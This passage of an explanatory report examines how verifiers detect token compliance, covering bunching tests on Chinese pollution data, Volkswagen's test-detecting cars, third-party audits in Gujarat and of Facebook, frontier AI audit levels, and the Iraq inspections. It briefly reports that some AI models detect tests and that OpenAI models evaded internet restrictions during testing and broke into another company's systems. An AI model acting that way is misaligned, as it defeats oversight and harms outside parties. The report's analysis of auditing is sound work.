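1. Group the reports so that one boundary falls exactly at the limit. A group running from 98 to 102 would mix the two sides and hide a jump.
2. Use the groups further away to estimate the smooth pattern. Here the count falls by two from each group to the next, which gives 38 days just below the limit and 36 just above it.
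3. Compare this with the reports. The city has 20 days too many just below the limit and 20 too few just above it.
4. Check whether chance could explain the difference. If each of the 74 days in the two middle groups fell below the limit with probability 38/74, the number below would typically vary by about 4.3 days. An excess of 20 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cities. Real data are less decisive, because one day's pollution resembles the next day's.
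5. Repeat the test at a false limit. At 90, the neighbouring counts are 42 and 40, so there is no jump where there is no reward.

Ghanem and Zhang used a more refined version that McCrary published in 2008. It estimates the height of the distribution exactly at the limit, once from the data below (*f*⁻) and once from the data above (*f*⁺), and calculates

*θ* = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻.

If reports are honest, *θ* should be close to zero. A clearly negative value means the distribution drops suddenly at the limit. Calculated from just the two middle groups, *θ* is about −1.29 for the invented city and would be −0.05 for the smooth pattern.

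In the real data, 61 of 111 cities had a significant drop at the threshold for coarse particles, the pollutant responsible for most bad days. Five or six would be expected by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. Tests at false limits found no convincing jumps. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a separate study of 37 large cities, also found a break at the threshold.

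The central government had missed this because it relied on the cities' own reports, and each report was plausible by itself. Ghanem and Zhang checked the result against visibility readings from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the grades. They formed 13 pairs of neighbouring cities and compared days with the same visibility and weather. In nine pairs, the two cities' pollution reports differed in ways that honest reporting should not produce. Most of the differences appeared on clear, calm days, when residents would find a false report harder to spot.

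Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated, depending on the year.

### Innocent causes of bunching

Results can cluster just under a limit without anybody changing the numbers. Some polluters keep a safety margin below the limit. A city may also close factories or restrict traffic when it expects a bad day. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this creates a hump below the limit but not a sudden drop at it, because no city can control its air precisely enough to reach 99 and never 101. They do not count such closures as manipulation, since the air really is cleaner that day. A verifier might still call them token compliance if the factories reopen as soon as the day has been counted.

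The scale can also create a jump. China's index converted pollution into points at different rates in different ranges, so even unmanipulated figures for coarse particles would show a jump at 50. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this by using the underlying measurements, which the government had kept confidential. Rounding can have a similar effect if an instrument reports only multiples of ten. Repeated attempts can too: a garage that adjusts each car until it just passes, and records only the final result, will have many narrow passes even though it invented none of them.

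The test also misses some kinds of cheating. A city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would shift the whole distribution and leave no jump.

### Making a check harder to stage

Theory favours random visits for keeping a party at work, and an unannounced visit prevents the party from preparing. But the hospital study suggests that a party can still make an extra effort once the inspectors arrive, so the verifier also needs evidence from the weeks when the inspectors are away.

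More frequent checks can help even if the dates are public. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, around sites that measured every third day. Performing one day in three may take too much effort, although Zou did find a gap at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

A second source of data is most useful when the party cannot switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021, final version 2026) tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for shutdowns timed to avoid bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. When a party runs its own monitor, the verifier should therefore examine the missing readings as well as the recorded ones. Hiring an outside firm to run the monitor does not fully solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, reports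 that cities award other contracts to the firms that run their monitoring stations, and that air pollution drops noticeably around the time these contracts are signed.

Testing in ordinary use matters most when the system being tested can detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars did and some AI models now do. When a laboratory test is unavoidable, Carder and colleagues suggest using surprise test sequences or changing the sequences periodically. In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for software that detects tests.

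The verifier should also return after the party declares the task complete. Volkswagen's 2014 update looked like a repair but made the deception more precise. Repeating the official laboratory test would not have revealed this, so the follow-up has to use the kind of test that exposed the problem.

### Costs and objections

These checks can be cheap compared with what they reveal. The contract for the West Virginia tests was worth about $69,000. Permanent monitoring costs more. According to EPA figures from 1993, an air-monitoring site cost $21,000 a year if it monitored one day in six and $41,000 if it monitored every day. Zou calculates that monitoring one day in six instead of daily saves about $12 million a year across some 600 sites, compared with a cost of $48 million for the whole network. After American states complained about the expense, the EPA granted exemptions from its rule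 that new fine-particle monitors must run at least every third day.

Random dates have practical problems too. Zou doubts that the calendar would stay secret. Field staff must know when to collect the filters, and they often work for the local governments that would benefit from knowing the dates.

Regulated parties also object that a visit disrupts the work it is supposed to improve. The study found that patients did better during visits, although Jena had thought the distraction might harm them.

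Manufacturers have a stronger argument that it may be unfair to apply a limit designed for a laboratory to driving on a steep road. The BMW in the West Virginia tests exceeded the limit tenfold in the hills, yet Yacobucci cites that car as evidence that a diesel could meet the standard. A verifier who treated every gap between test and road results as cheating would raise many false alarms.

The High Court in London considered this question in a case about 20 sample cars from several manufacturers, on which roughly 1.6 million claims depended. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the drivers argued that emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. In July 2026 the judge rejected that view and required proof that a device's purpose was to make the car behave differently when it recognised the test. She found such devices in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars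 but in none of the Fords, Renaults or Nissans. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that the drivers' lawyers called her interpretation much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and that both sides were considering appeals.

Under such a rule, a measured gap only starts an investigation, and the verifier still needs the software or the company's internal emails to prove intent. If the rule instead set a separate limit for ordinary use, with an allowance for hills and cold weather, a road result above that limit would itself be a violation.

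## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they check

Few verifiers have the staff to repeat tests, measure conduct on days without inspections and return after the work is finished. Many instead require the regulated company to hire a third-party auditor, an organisation that is neither the company nor part of the government. The auditor may know more than any government inspector, but the company usually chooses it, pays it and strongly influences what the auditor sees.

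### How an auditor's incentives produce a clean report

A company that wants a clean report can look for a lenient auditor. An auditor that reports a failure may lose the client and put off others, so it has a reason to overlook the failure. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business to the auditor, *h* the chance of losing it by reporting a failure, and *w* the cost of the checks that the auditor can skip if it has already decided to report success. If a false report comes to light with probability *s* and then costs the auditor *L*, an auditor that cares only about money will report honestly when

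*sL* > *hV* + *w*.

Suppose the future business is worth $2 million, an honest report has a 50% chance of losing it, the checks cost $200,000, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million. The chance of exposure must be above 12% to keep the auditor honest. If the auditor could not lose the client by telling the truth, a chance above 2% would be enough.

Competition on fees makes this worse, because a company that only needs the certificate will take the cheapest offer, and an auditor can always charge less by measuring less. Selling the client other services raises *V*. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud.

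An auditor can also produce a misleading report without lying. A company might commission an audit of only its best-run factory, or ask the auditor to confirm a statement that the company's managers wrote. The auditor then reports truthfully, but the reader learns little about the rest of the company.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. The rules included several safeguards that reformers often propose. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Factories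 paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system, which had four parts:

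- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

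Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the colleges' readings for particles from boiler chimneys with the auditors' readings.

| Particle readings | Auditors' reports | Colleges' repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Old system: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
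| New system: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 39% | 14% |

The repeat checks found few plants in the range just below the limit, so the bunching of audit results there is unlikely to have an innocent cause. Some auditors also seem to have reported a narrow pass for very clean plants, presumably because inventing a figure cost less than measuring one.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false reports of compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants in both groups knew their audit dates but not when the colleges would come. Cleaning up for the audit could therefore explain part of the original gap, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

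Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had chosen them. So the improvement did not come from better auditors either. The difference within each firm also counts against the idea that auditors became honest only because they had more money, since extra income would have helped them do better work at every plant.

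The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. Pay for accuracy began a year after the other parts, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution in the new system jumped just as this pay began, which suggests that it helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

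Honest reports also led some plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.4. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Most of it came from water, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

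The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be severely punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, under 10% were. An honest audit therefore gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish what the audit found.

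The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They add that the benefits could shrink after the first two years if the people who repeat the readings start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted much of the system. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state since March 2015, and industry pays a fixed price for each audit.

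### Three clean reports on Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case over Facebook's privacy promises to users. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it regularly. The Daily Herald reports that Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, and that the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

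PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2013) covered the first 180 days and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. PwC (2015) reached the same conclusion about the next two years, as did PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017) about the two years to February 2017. The three reports cover consecutive periods totaling four and a half years.

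During that time Cambridge Analytica, a political data consultancy, obtained personal data on millions of Facebook users. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) places this in the period covered by the third report, while the Daily Herald says only that it may have happened then. PwC had found three times that Facebook's privacy programme was in place and working, but in 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order in three ways, including by failing to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks.

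This does not prove that PwC softened its findings to keep a client. PwC examined "Management's Assertion", a statement in which Facebook described its own programme, and judged it against criteria specific to Facebook. A programme can pass such a test and still miss important risks if neither the description nor the criteria cover them. The 2015 assessment also left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently, so the FTC wrote to ask what the assessment had covered.

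William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a stricter order that requires the assessor to rely on its own fact-gathering and sampling. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is following the required programme, and a false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. Only a new privacy committee of the board, not Zuckerberg, can remove the compliance officers.

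### Reviewing whether AI companies follow their own frameworks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outside party review whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. The review would not judge whether the framework is good enough.

Homewood and co-authors expect reviews to make companies more likely to comply and to reassure people inside and outside those companies. The drawbacks they see are cost, possible damage to the company's reputation and the risk of leaking sensitive information. They think companies can partly manage these drawbacks by copying practices from other industries. They compare options for who conducts the review, what evidence the reviewer may use, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the reviewer discloses, when the review takes place and how its findings affect development and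 release. For each of these, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

How a review is done largely determines whether it can expose token compliance. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model before release for whether it can help someone make biological weapons. In a weak review, the company hires one firm, gives it the final test reports and announces afterwards that a review took place. If staff ran a shortened test and wrote it up as the full one, the firm will probably not notice. In a strong review, a team that includes AI specialists reads the original test logs, interviews the people who ran the tests and publishes its conclusions in its own words.

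Even the strong review would check the company against a standard the company wrote, which was also a weakness of the Facebook assessments. If the company's framework promises only to "consider" test results, the company will pass as long as somebody considered them. The reviewer can reduce this problem by reporting which promises were too vague to check.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of a clean report also depends on what the auditor would have noticed if the company had been hiding something. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit of a frontier AI developer state its "AI Assurance Level", from 1 to 4. They describe the cost estimates in the table as very uncertain.

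| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What a deceptive company could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Almost anything it conceals on purpose |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Secret training runs; long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
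| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At level 1 the auditor mostly tests a model through the same kind of interface customers use, and largely accepts what the company tells it. At level 2 it repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads decision records, interviews staff and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. At level 3 it may examine any system or decision and can see how the company uses its computing power. Level 4 adds tamper-evident records built into the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent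 audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers.

Suppose a company tests its public model carefully but secretly trains a stronger one and uses it internally without testing. An auditor at level 1 could truthfully report that the public model passed, and so could one at level 2, where the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A level 3 auditor should discover the second model if its training run was large, because they would see computing power that the company couldn't account for. If the company had also falsified its computing records, the auditor would have a good chance of finding the model only at level 4.

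A narrow audit can mislead even when the company hides nothing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many models at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so auditors may be right about one model and still learn little about the company's overall risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives a recent example in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It recommends giving evaluators access much like an employee's, usually inside the developer's offices. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026.

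Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. The levels they recommend for now can catch a careless company but not one determined to lie. Level 2 is still useful against token compliance, because much of it is a gap between written policy and practice that the company has made little effort to hide.

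Those two levels also allow the company to pay its auditor. From level 3 up, someone else must pay. The paper calls for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026 but does not choose one, because there is little evidence on which works best. It cites the Gujarat experiment as one of the few exceptions. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more auditing, although the proposal would also place new restrictions on them.

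### What companies do with the findings

Even an accurate audit can become token compliance if the company that commissioned it changes nothing in response. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence of what happens after outsiders find a problem. They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 211 of these findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

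Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

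The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, because a company may fix a problem quietly or without crediting whoever found it. But an outsider can't distinguish such fixes from inaction, and in a dispute over token compliance the verifier needs to know whether the repair happened. The study also includes reports by governments and academics, so it does not show that auditors chosen by companies have less influence than others. It suggests formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to check the repairs, as in the regulation of food, drugs and aviation. A simple version would give the company 30 days to accept or dispute each serious finding in writing, and have the evaluator repeat the test after the company says it has fixed the problem.

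### Who should choose the auditor

In September 2026 the leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Evaluators who refuse the company's money still have this problem. Developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get to test the next model. In the earlier formula, *V* then includes future access as well as future fees.

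Companies have reasonable arguments for choosing their own auditors. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include large developers. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes those members' practices, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they should be secure and fit for purpose. A developer knows which specialists understand its systems, and there aren't many. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. A public body that assigned auditors by lot might send a specialist in biological risks to examine a problem with deceptive models.

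Duflo and colleagues accept that assigning the same auditor for more than a year may be better than changing auditors often when an auditor must first learn a client's affairs. They also suggest that auditors in a market with few firms may guard their reputations more carefully, even when clients hire them. But they add that recent American history shows concern for reputation is not enough by itself.

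Confidentiality is a weaker argument for letting companies choose their auditors. An auditor could leak trade secrets, and a stolen copy of a model could do great harm, so developers are right to insist on vetting, controlled devices and work on their own premises. But these protections depend on who qualifies as an auditor and how the auditor works, so a public body could choose from a list of vetted auditors. Speed is a stronger argument, because developers change their systems constantly and an audit can be out of date within weeks. Appointing a new auditor for each release would cause delays, but an auditor assigned for three years would know the company as well as one the company had picked.

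The greatest obstacle to copying Gujarat's approach is measurement. The colleges could repeat an auditor's readings because they used the same instruments and procedures as the auditor. AI evaluators have no agreed method, and researchers told NPR that evaluation results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so paying them to agree could reward caution or copying each other. Repeat checks would work better for factual matters, such as whether the company ran a promised test before a release and reported all the results.

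On balance, a public body should assign the auditor when outsiders will rely on the report, while a company can reasonably pick its own experts for advice or early testing. The body could match auditors to the relevant risks, choose at random among those who qualify, and let the company object to a conflict of interest but not to a reputation for strictness. A levy on developers could pay for the audits. At $1 million per company, level 2 audits of six developers would cost about $6 million a year, and repeating a fifth of the work would add roughly $1.2 million. These sums are tiny for the companies involved, but the supply of qualified people may limit audits more than money does.

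The evidence for assigning auditors comes mainly from one experiment with factories, and a public body can also fail. Gujarat's regulator had treated the old audit reports as a formality, partly because it did not trust them, and the dirtiest plants had reason to fear honest reports because the regulator threatened to cut off factories' electricity. Assigned auditors would probably give AI regulators more accurate reports, but would change companies' conduct much less if nobody acted on the findings.

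Whether a public body has the power to assign auditors differs between Europe and the United States. Where none does, a company can still give up some of its control. It can sign a multi-year contract that bars it from dismissing the auditor over a bad report, publish the terms, and let the auditor release its conclusions without the company's permission. Auditors can also limit the share of their fees that comes from any one client, although the usual thresholds are hard to meet in such a small market. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and an auditor with six clients paying equal fees gets about 17% from each.

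## Telling stalling from inability, with the case of Iraq

An auditor can establish that a task is unfinished and still not know why. Parties that are stalling and parties that can't do the work both miss deadlines, hand over thin documents and ask for more time. Before the 2003 war, Iraq fell short for both reasons, but American and British leaders treated nearly all of its failures as stalling.

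### Resolution 1284 and its tasks

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles, so that inspectors could verify and destroy them. Sanctions on Iraq's exports would end once the Council agreed disarmament was complete, as Blix (2003) recalls in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the second of two UN inspectorates in Iraq. The first had destroyed large quantities of weapons but left in December 1998 with the work unfinished.

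A year later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) set up the second inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend sanctions in return for something short of complete disarmament. The plan had four steps:

1. Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, the inspectors would list the "key remaining disarmament tasks". What each task required had to be "clearly defined and precise".
2. The inspectors would report when their monitoring system was fully operational, which would start a period of 120 days.
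3. If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" during that period, including by making progress on the tasks, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time.
4. If the inspectors later reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

The tasks gave Iraq a nearer goal than complete disarmament. Critics of the first inspectorate had argued that Iraq had little reason to cooperate unless it could "see the light at the end of the tunnel", a phrase used by China's representative and quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM*. But Iraq could not see the final list of tasks until it had admitted the inspectors, as Blix acknowledged in a 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, *Anticipating Inspections*. The Council was also divided, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia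 abstained, according to the United Nations (1999).

Iraq wanted the sanctions eased first and kept the inspectors out for nearly three years. Hidden weapons would have been an obvious reason to refuse, but a government without them might also have refused, because the tasks were unknown and any permanent member of the Council could veto each renewal of the suspension of sanctions.

### Process and substance

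Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, after appeals from Arab states and pressure from the United States. In November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and required immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that the drafters had deliberately left several points ambiguous, including how serious a failure would count as a breach, who would decide, and whether the use of force needed another resolution.

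Inspections resumed on 27 November. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report* (2003) records more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites in three months, all without notice and nearly all with prompt access. Iraq also met the deadline for a new declaration of its weapons programmes, which ran to more than 12,000 pages.

On 27 January 2003, Blix told the Council that Iraq was cooperating on process but not on substance. Process meant giving inspectors access, transport and offices, while substance meant handing over any banned weapons or providing evidence that none remained. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* quotes his remark that it was "not enough to open doors".

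Blix gave examples of what was missing from Iraq's declaration, most of which reprinted earlier documents. An Iraqi air force record indicated that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq said it had destroyed its 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but had no convincing evidence that it had done so.

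The distinction between process and substance guards against a common form of token compliance, in which a party gives inspectors access to every site but still hides what they are looking for. The 2015 road-map with Iran required only cooperation on process, in the form of meetings and written answers. But cooperation on substance depends on ability as well as willingness. A government can't hand over weapons it doesn't have, or prove that it destroyed its weapons if no evidence of the destruction survives.

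### The tasks arrive as the inspectors leave

By early March, UNMOVIC had sorted the open questions into 29 clusters. UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament* reports that each cluster ended with what Iraq could do to resolve it. UNMOVIC drafted a list of twelve key tasks from these clusters, chosen mainly by how dangerous each weapon would be if it existed. The Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003) reproduces the draft. Ten of the tasks concerned particular weapons or technologies, such as anthrax, the nerve agent VX and Scud missiles.

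The other two tasks covered undeclared agents and any banned activity since 1998. They had no clear end, because nobody can fully document the absence of unnamed things. UNMOVIC admitted that it was often difficult to define every way of resolving an issue. Its first suggestion, where it applied, was for Iraq to present any remaining banned items, which Iraq could not do if it had none left.

Iraq made quick progress on one concrete task, destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles. Iraq had declared the missile, which had flown 183 km in a test, over the 150 km limit. Iraq argued that the missile was legal, but a panel of international experts disagreed, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. By 7 March it had destroyed 34, and on 19 March Germany's foreign minister put the total at 70. Blix called the destruction the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s.

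According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council on 7 March that Iraq's recent efforts were active, or even "proactive", but came too late to count as immediate. He estimated that the key tasks would take months, even if Iraq helped and outside pressure continued.

UNMOVIC set no dates for individual tasks, but Britain proposed six tests that Iraq would have to pass within days. One was for Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, to admit on television that he had hidden weapons. Another was to surrender mobile biological laboratories. Inspectors had looked for such laboratories and found no evidence of them. A government that had none could not have passed. A firm date does not help a verifier tell stalling from inability if only a guilty party could pass the test.

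UNMOVIC gave Council members its draft list of tasks on 17 March, the same day the UN ordered its inspectors out of Iraq. The war began two days later, before the Council had approved any of the tasks.

### What the search after the war found

The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) describes a few old, abandoned chemical munitions but concludes that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible indications that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

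The group could not examine all of Iraq's conventional munitions because there were too many, so it concentrated on the most likely sites. It investigated 11 depots where earlier intelligence had suggested that Iraq was moving or storing chemical weapons, and found other plausible explanations for the activity there. At the depot with the strongest suspected link, it found no chemical weapons activity.

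The belief that Iraq was hiding stockpiles was therefore a false alarm, but several other suspicions were sound. After the 1991 war, Iraq at first kept chemical weapons and made false declarations about them. It later imported 380 missile engines illegally. In 2002, it resubmitted an old document without a table showing the import of about 650 kg of material for growing bacteria. Iraq had also renumbered the pages, which led Blix to think it had left the table out deliberately. Iraq's intelligence service also ran secret laboratories from 1991 to 2003, where it tested poisons on people. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of weapons work there, but the regime or looters had cleared out many of the sites.

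Saddam also intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), which introduced the Iraq Inquiry's findings, said that Saddam was violating obligations the Security Council had imposed.

Iraq was partly to blame for the missing proof. It had destroyed the hidden weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and said it had destroyed all its documents on biological weapons along with them. By 2003 it could no longer supply the proof. Iraq offered to measure the chemicals and anthrax it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted the method would work. Even a perfect measurement would have shown only how much Iraq had destroyed, not how much it had made.

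Blix would not close a file just because Iraq could not prove a negative. Without solid evidence, he told the Council in January, the inspectors must conclude that the absence of a weapon was "not assured". This was a reasonable burden of proof for a state that had used chemical weapons. But a burden of proof only determines who loses when evidence is missing, and does not make it more likely that the weapons exist. Blix recognised this, and warned that nobody should assume that the missing 1,000 tonnes existed.

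Political leaders were less careful. The Iraq Inquiry records that Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, called Iraq's declaration "patently false" in December 2002, and that his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called Iraq's denial an "obvious falsehood". Iraq would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them, so the denial was not evidence of either. According to the inquiry, the United States concluded, before the inspectors had properly begun their work, that Saddam would not take his final opportunity.

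### How much a missed milestone proves

Suppose a verifier thinks that a party is equally likely to be stalling or in honest difficulty. A stalling party misses a given milestone with probability 0.6, and an honest one with probability 0.3. When the party misses a milestone, the odds that it is stalling become

new odds = old odds × (0.6/0.3).

The odds start at 1 to 1, so one miss raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the party misses three milestones for unrelated reasons, the odds double three times, to 8 to 1, or 89%.

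Now suppose all three milestones depend on the same archive, so that the party either meets all of them or misses all of them. The chance of three misses is then the same as the chance of one, 0.6 for a stalling party and 0.3 for an honest one, so the second and third misses provide no further evidence of stalling.

| Milestones missed | Probability of stalling if the causes are separate | Probability of stalling if one cause explains every miss |
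|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% |

Three misses can even be evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest party's misses all come from the lost archive, while a stalling party decides separately whether to meet each milestone. The honest party still misses all three with probability 0.3, but the stalling party does so with probability only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The probability of stalling then falls to 42%. This case is extreme, because a stalling party usually makes one decision to stall, but it shows that the number of misses can mislead a verifier who doesn't know their causes.

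UNMOVIC reported that items in Iraq were most often unaccounted for because documents or other evidence were lacking, so the 29 clusters were not 29 separate signs of concealment. But the illegal missile engines and the missing table had nothing to do with lost records and deserved to be weighed separately.

Blix had good reason to doubt that the records were lost. In February and March Iraq supplied the names of many people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction, and he argued that a government with such detailed information must surely have records of the quantities too.

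The nuclear file slightly supports Iraq's explanation. By December 1998 the IAEA had accounted for all the nuclear material that mattered to Iraq's weapons programme and had no unresolved disarmament issues, although some documents were missing. The same government had been in power throughout, so the difference between the nuclear file and the others suggests that progress depended partly on what evidence survived. Another possible reason for the difference is that a nuclear programme may be harder to hide than a store of anthrax.

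### Evidence that separates the two

A verifier can learn more from evidence that a stalling party would be reluctant to produce. Suppose a party blames its delay on a lack of expertise and the verifier offers to send experts. If 80% of honest parties use them but only 20% of stalling ones do, refusing to use them quadruples the odds that the party is stalling. After one missed milestone, this raises the probability of stalling from 67% to 89%, as much as two more unrelated misses would. If the party uses the experts, the probability falls to 33%.

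The table lists four kinds of evidence that usually distinguish stalling from inability better than missed dates do. The last column draws on Blix's statements and the reports from UNMOVIC and UN News.

| Evidence | Party in honest difficulty | Stalling party | Iraq by March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted disclosure | Volunteers records and sites, including embarrassing ones | Discloses only what the verifier asks for or already knows | Mostly repeated old declarations, but had begun digging up destroyed bombs on its own initiative |
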